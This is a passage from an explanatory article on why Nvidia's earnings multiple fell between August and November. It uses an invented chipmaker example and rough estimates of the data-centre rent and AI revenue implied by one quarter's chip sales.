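| Market value divided by annualised net income | over 20 | about 11 |

In November, investors paid roughly half as much for each dollar of Nvidia's current profit as they had in August. That can be reasonable, because a share entitles its owner to part of the company's future profits, which may fall even while current profits are rising.

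In an invented example, investors expect a chipmaker to earn $10 billion this year and $20 billion in each of the next nine years, a total of $190 billion. The company then announces that it will earn $12 billion this year and $22 billion next year, both better than expected. But investors now believe that its customers are overbuilding and that it will earn only $8 billion in each of the remaining eight years. The total falls to $98 billion. Ignoring interest, the shares should lose almost half their value that day, despite the company's record results.

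Neither the fall in Nvidia's shares nor their rise after the August call shows whether Huang's claim about AI's profits in August 2026 was correct. A share price reflects both investors' expectations for many years ahead and the return they want for taking the risk, and the price alone doesn't show which of these has changed.

Strong chip sales can even be a reason for doubt. At Huang's prices, the $107.6 billion of data-centre products Nvidia sold in one quarter would equip about 2.7 gigawatts of new data centres. Their owners would need roughly $35 billion of rent a year to earn a 9% return. If AI companies spend half their revenue on compute, they would need an extra $70 billion a year from customers, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised revenue, to cover that rent.
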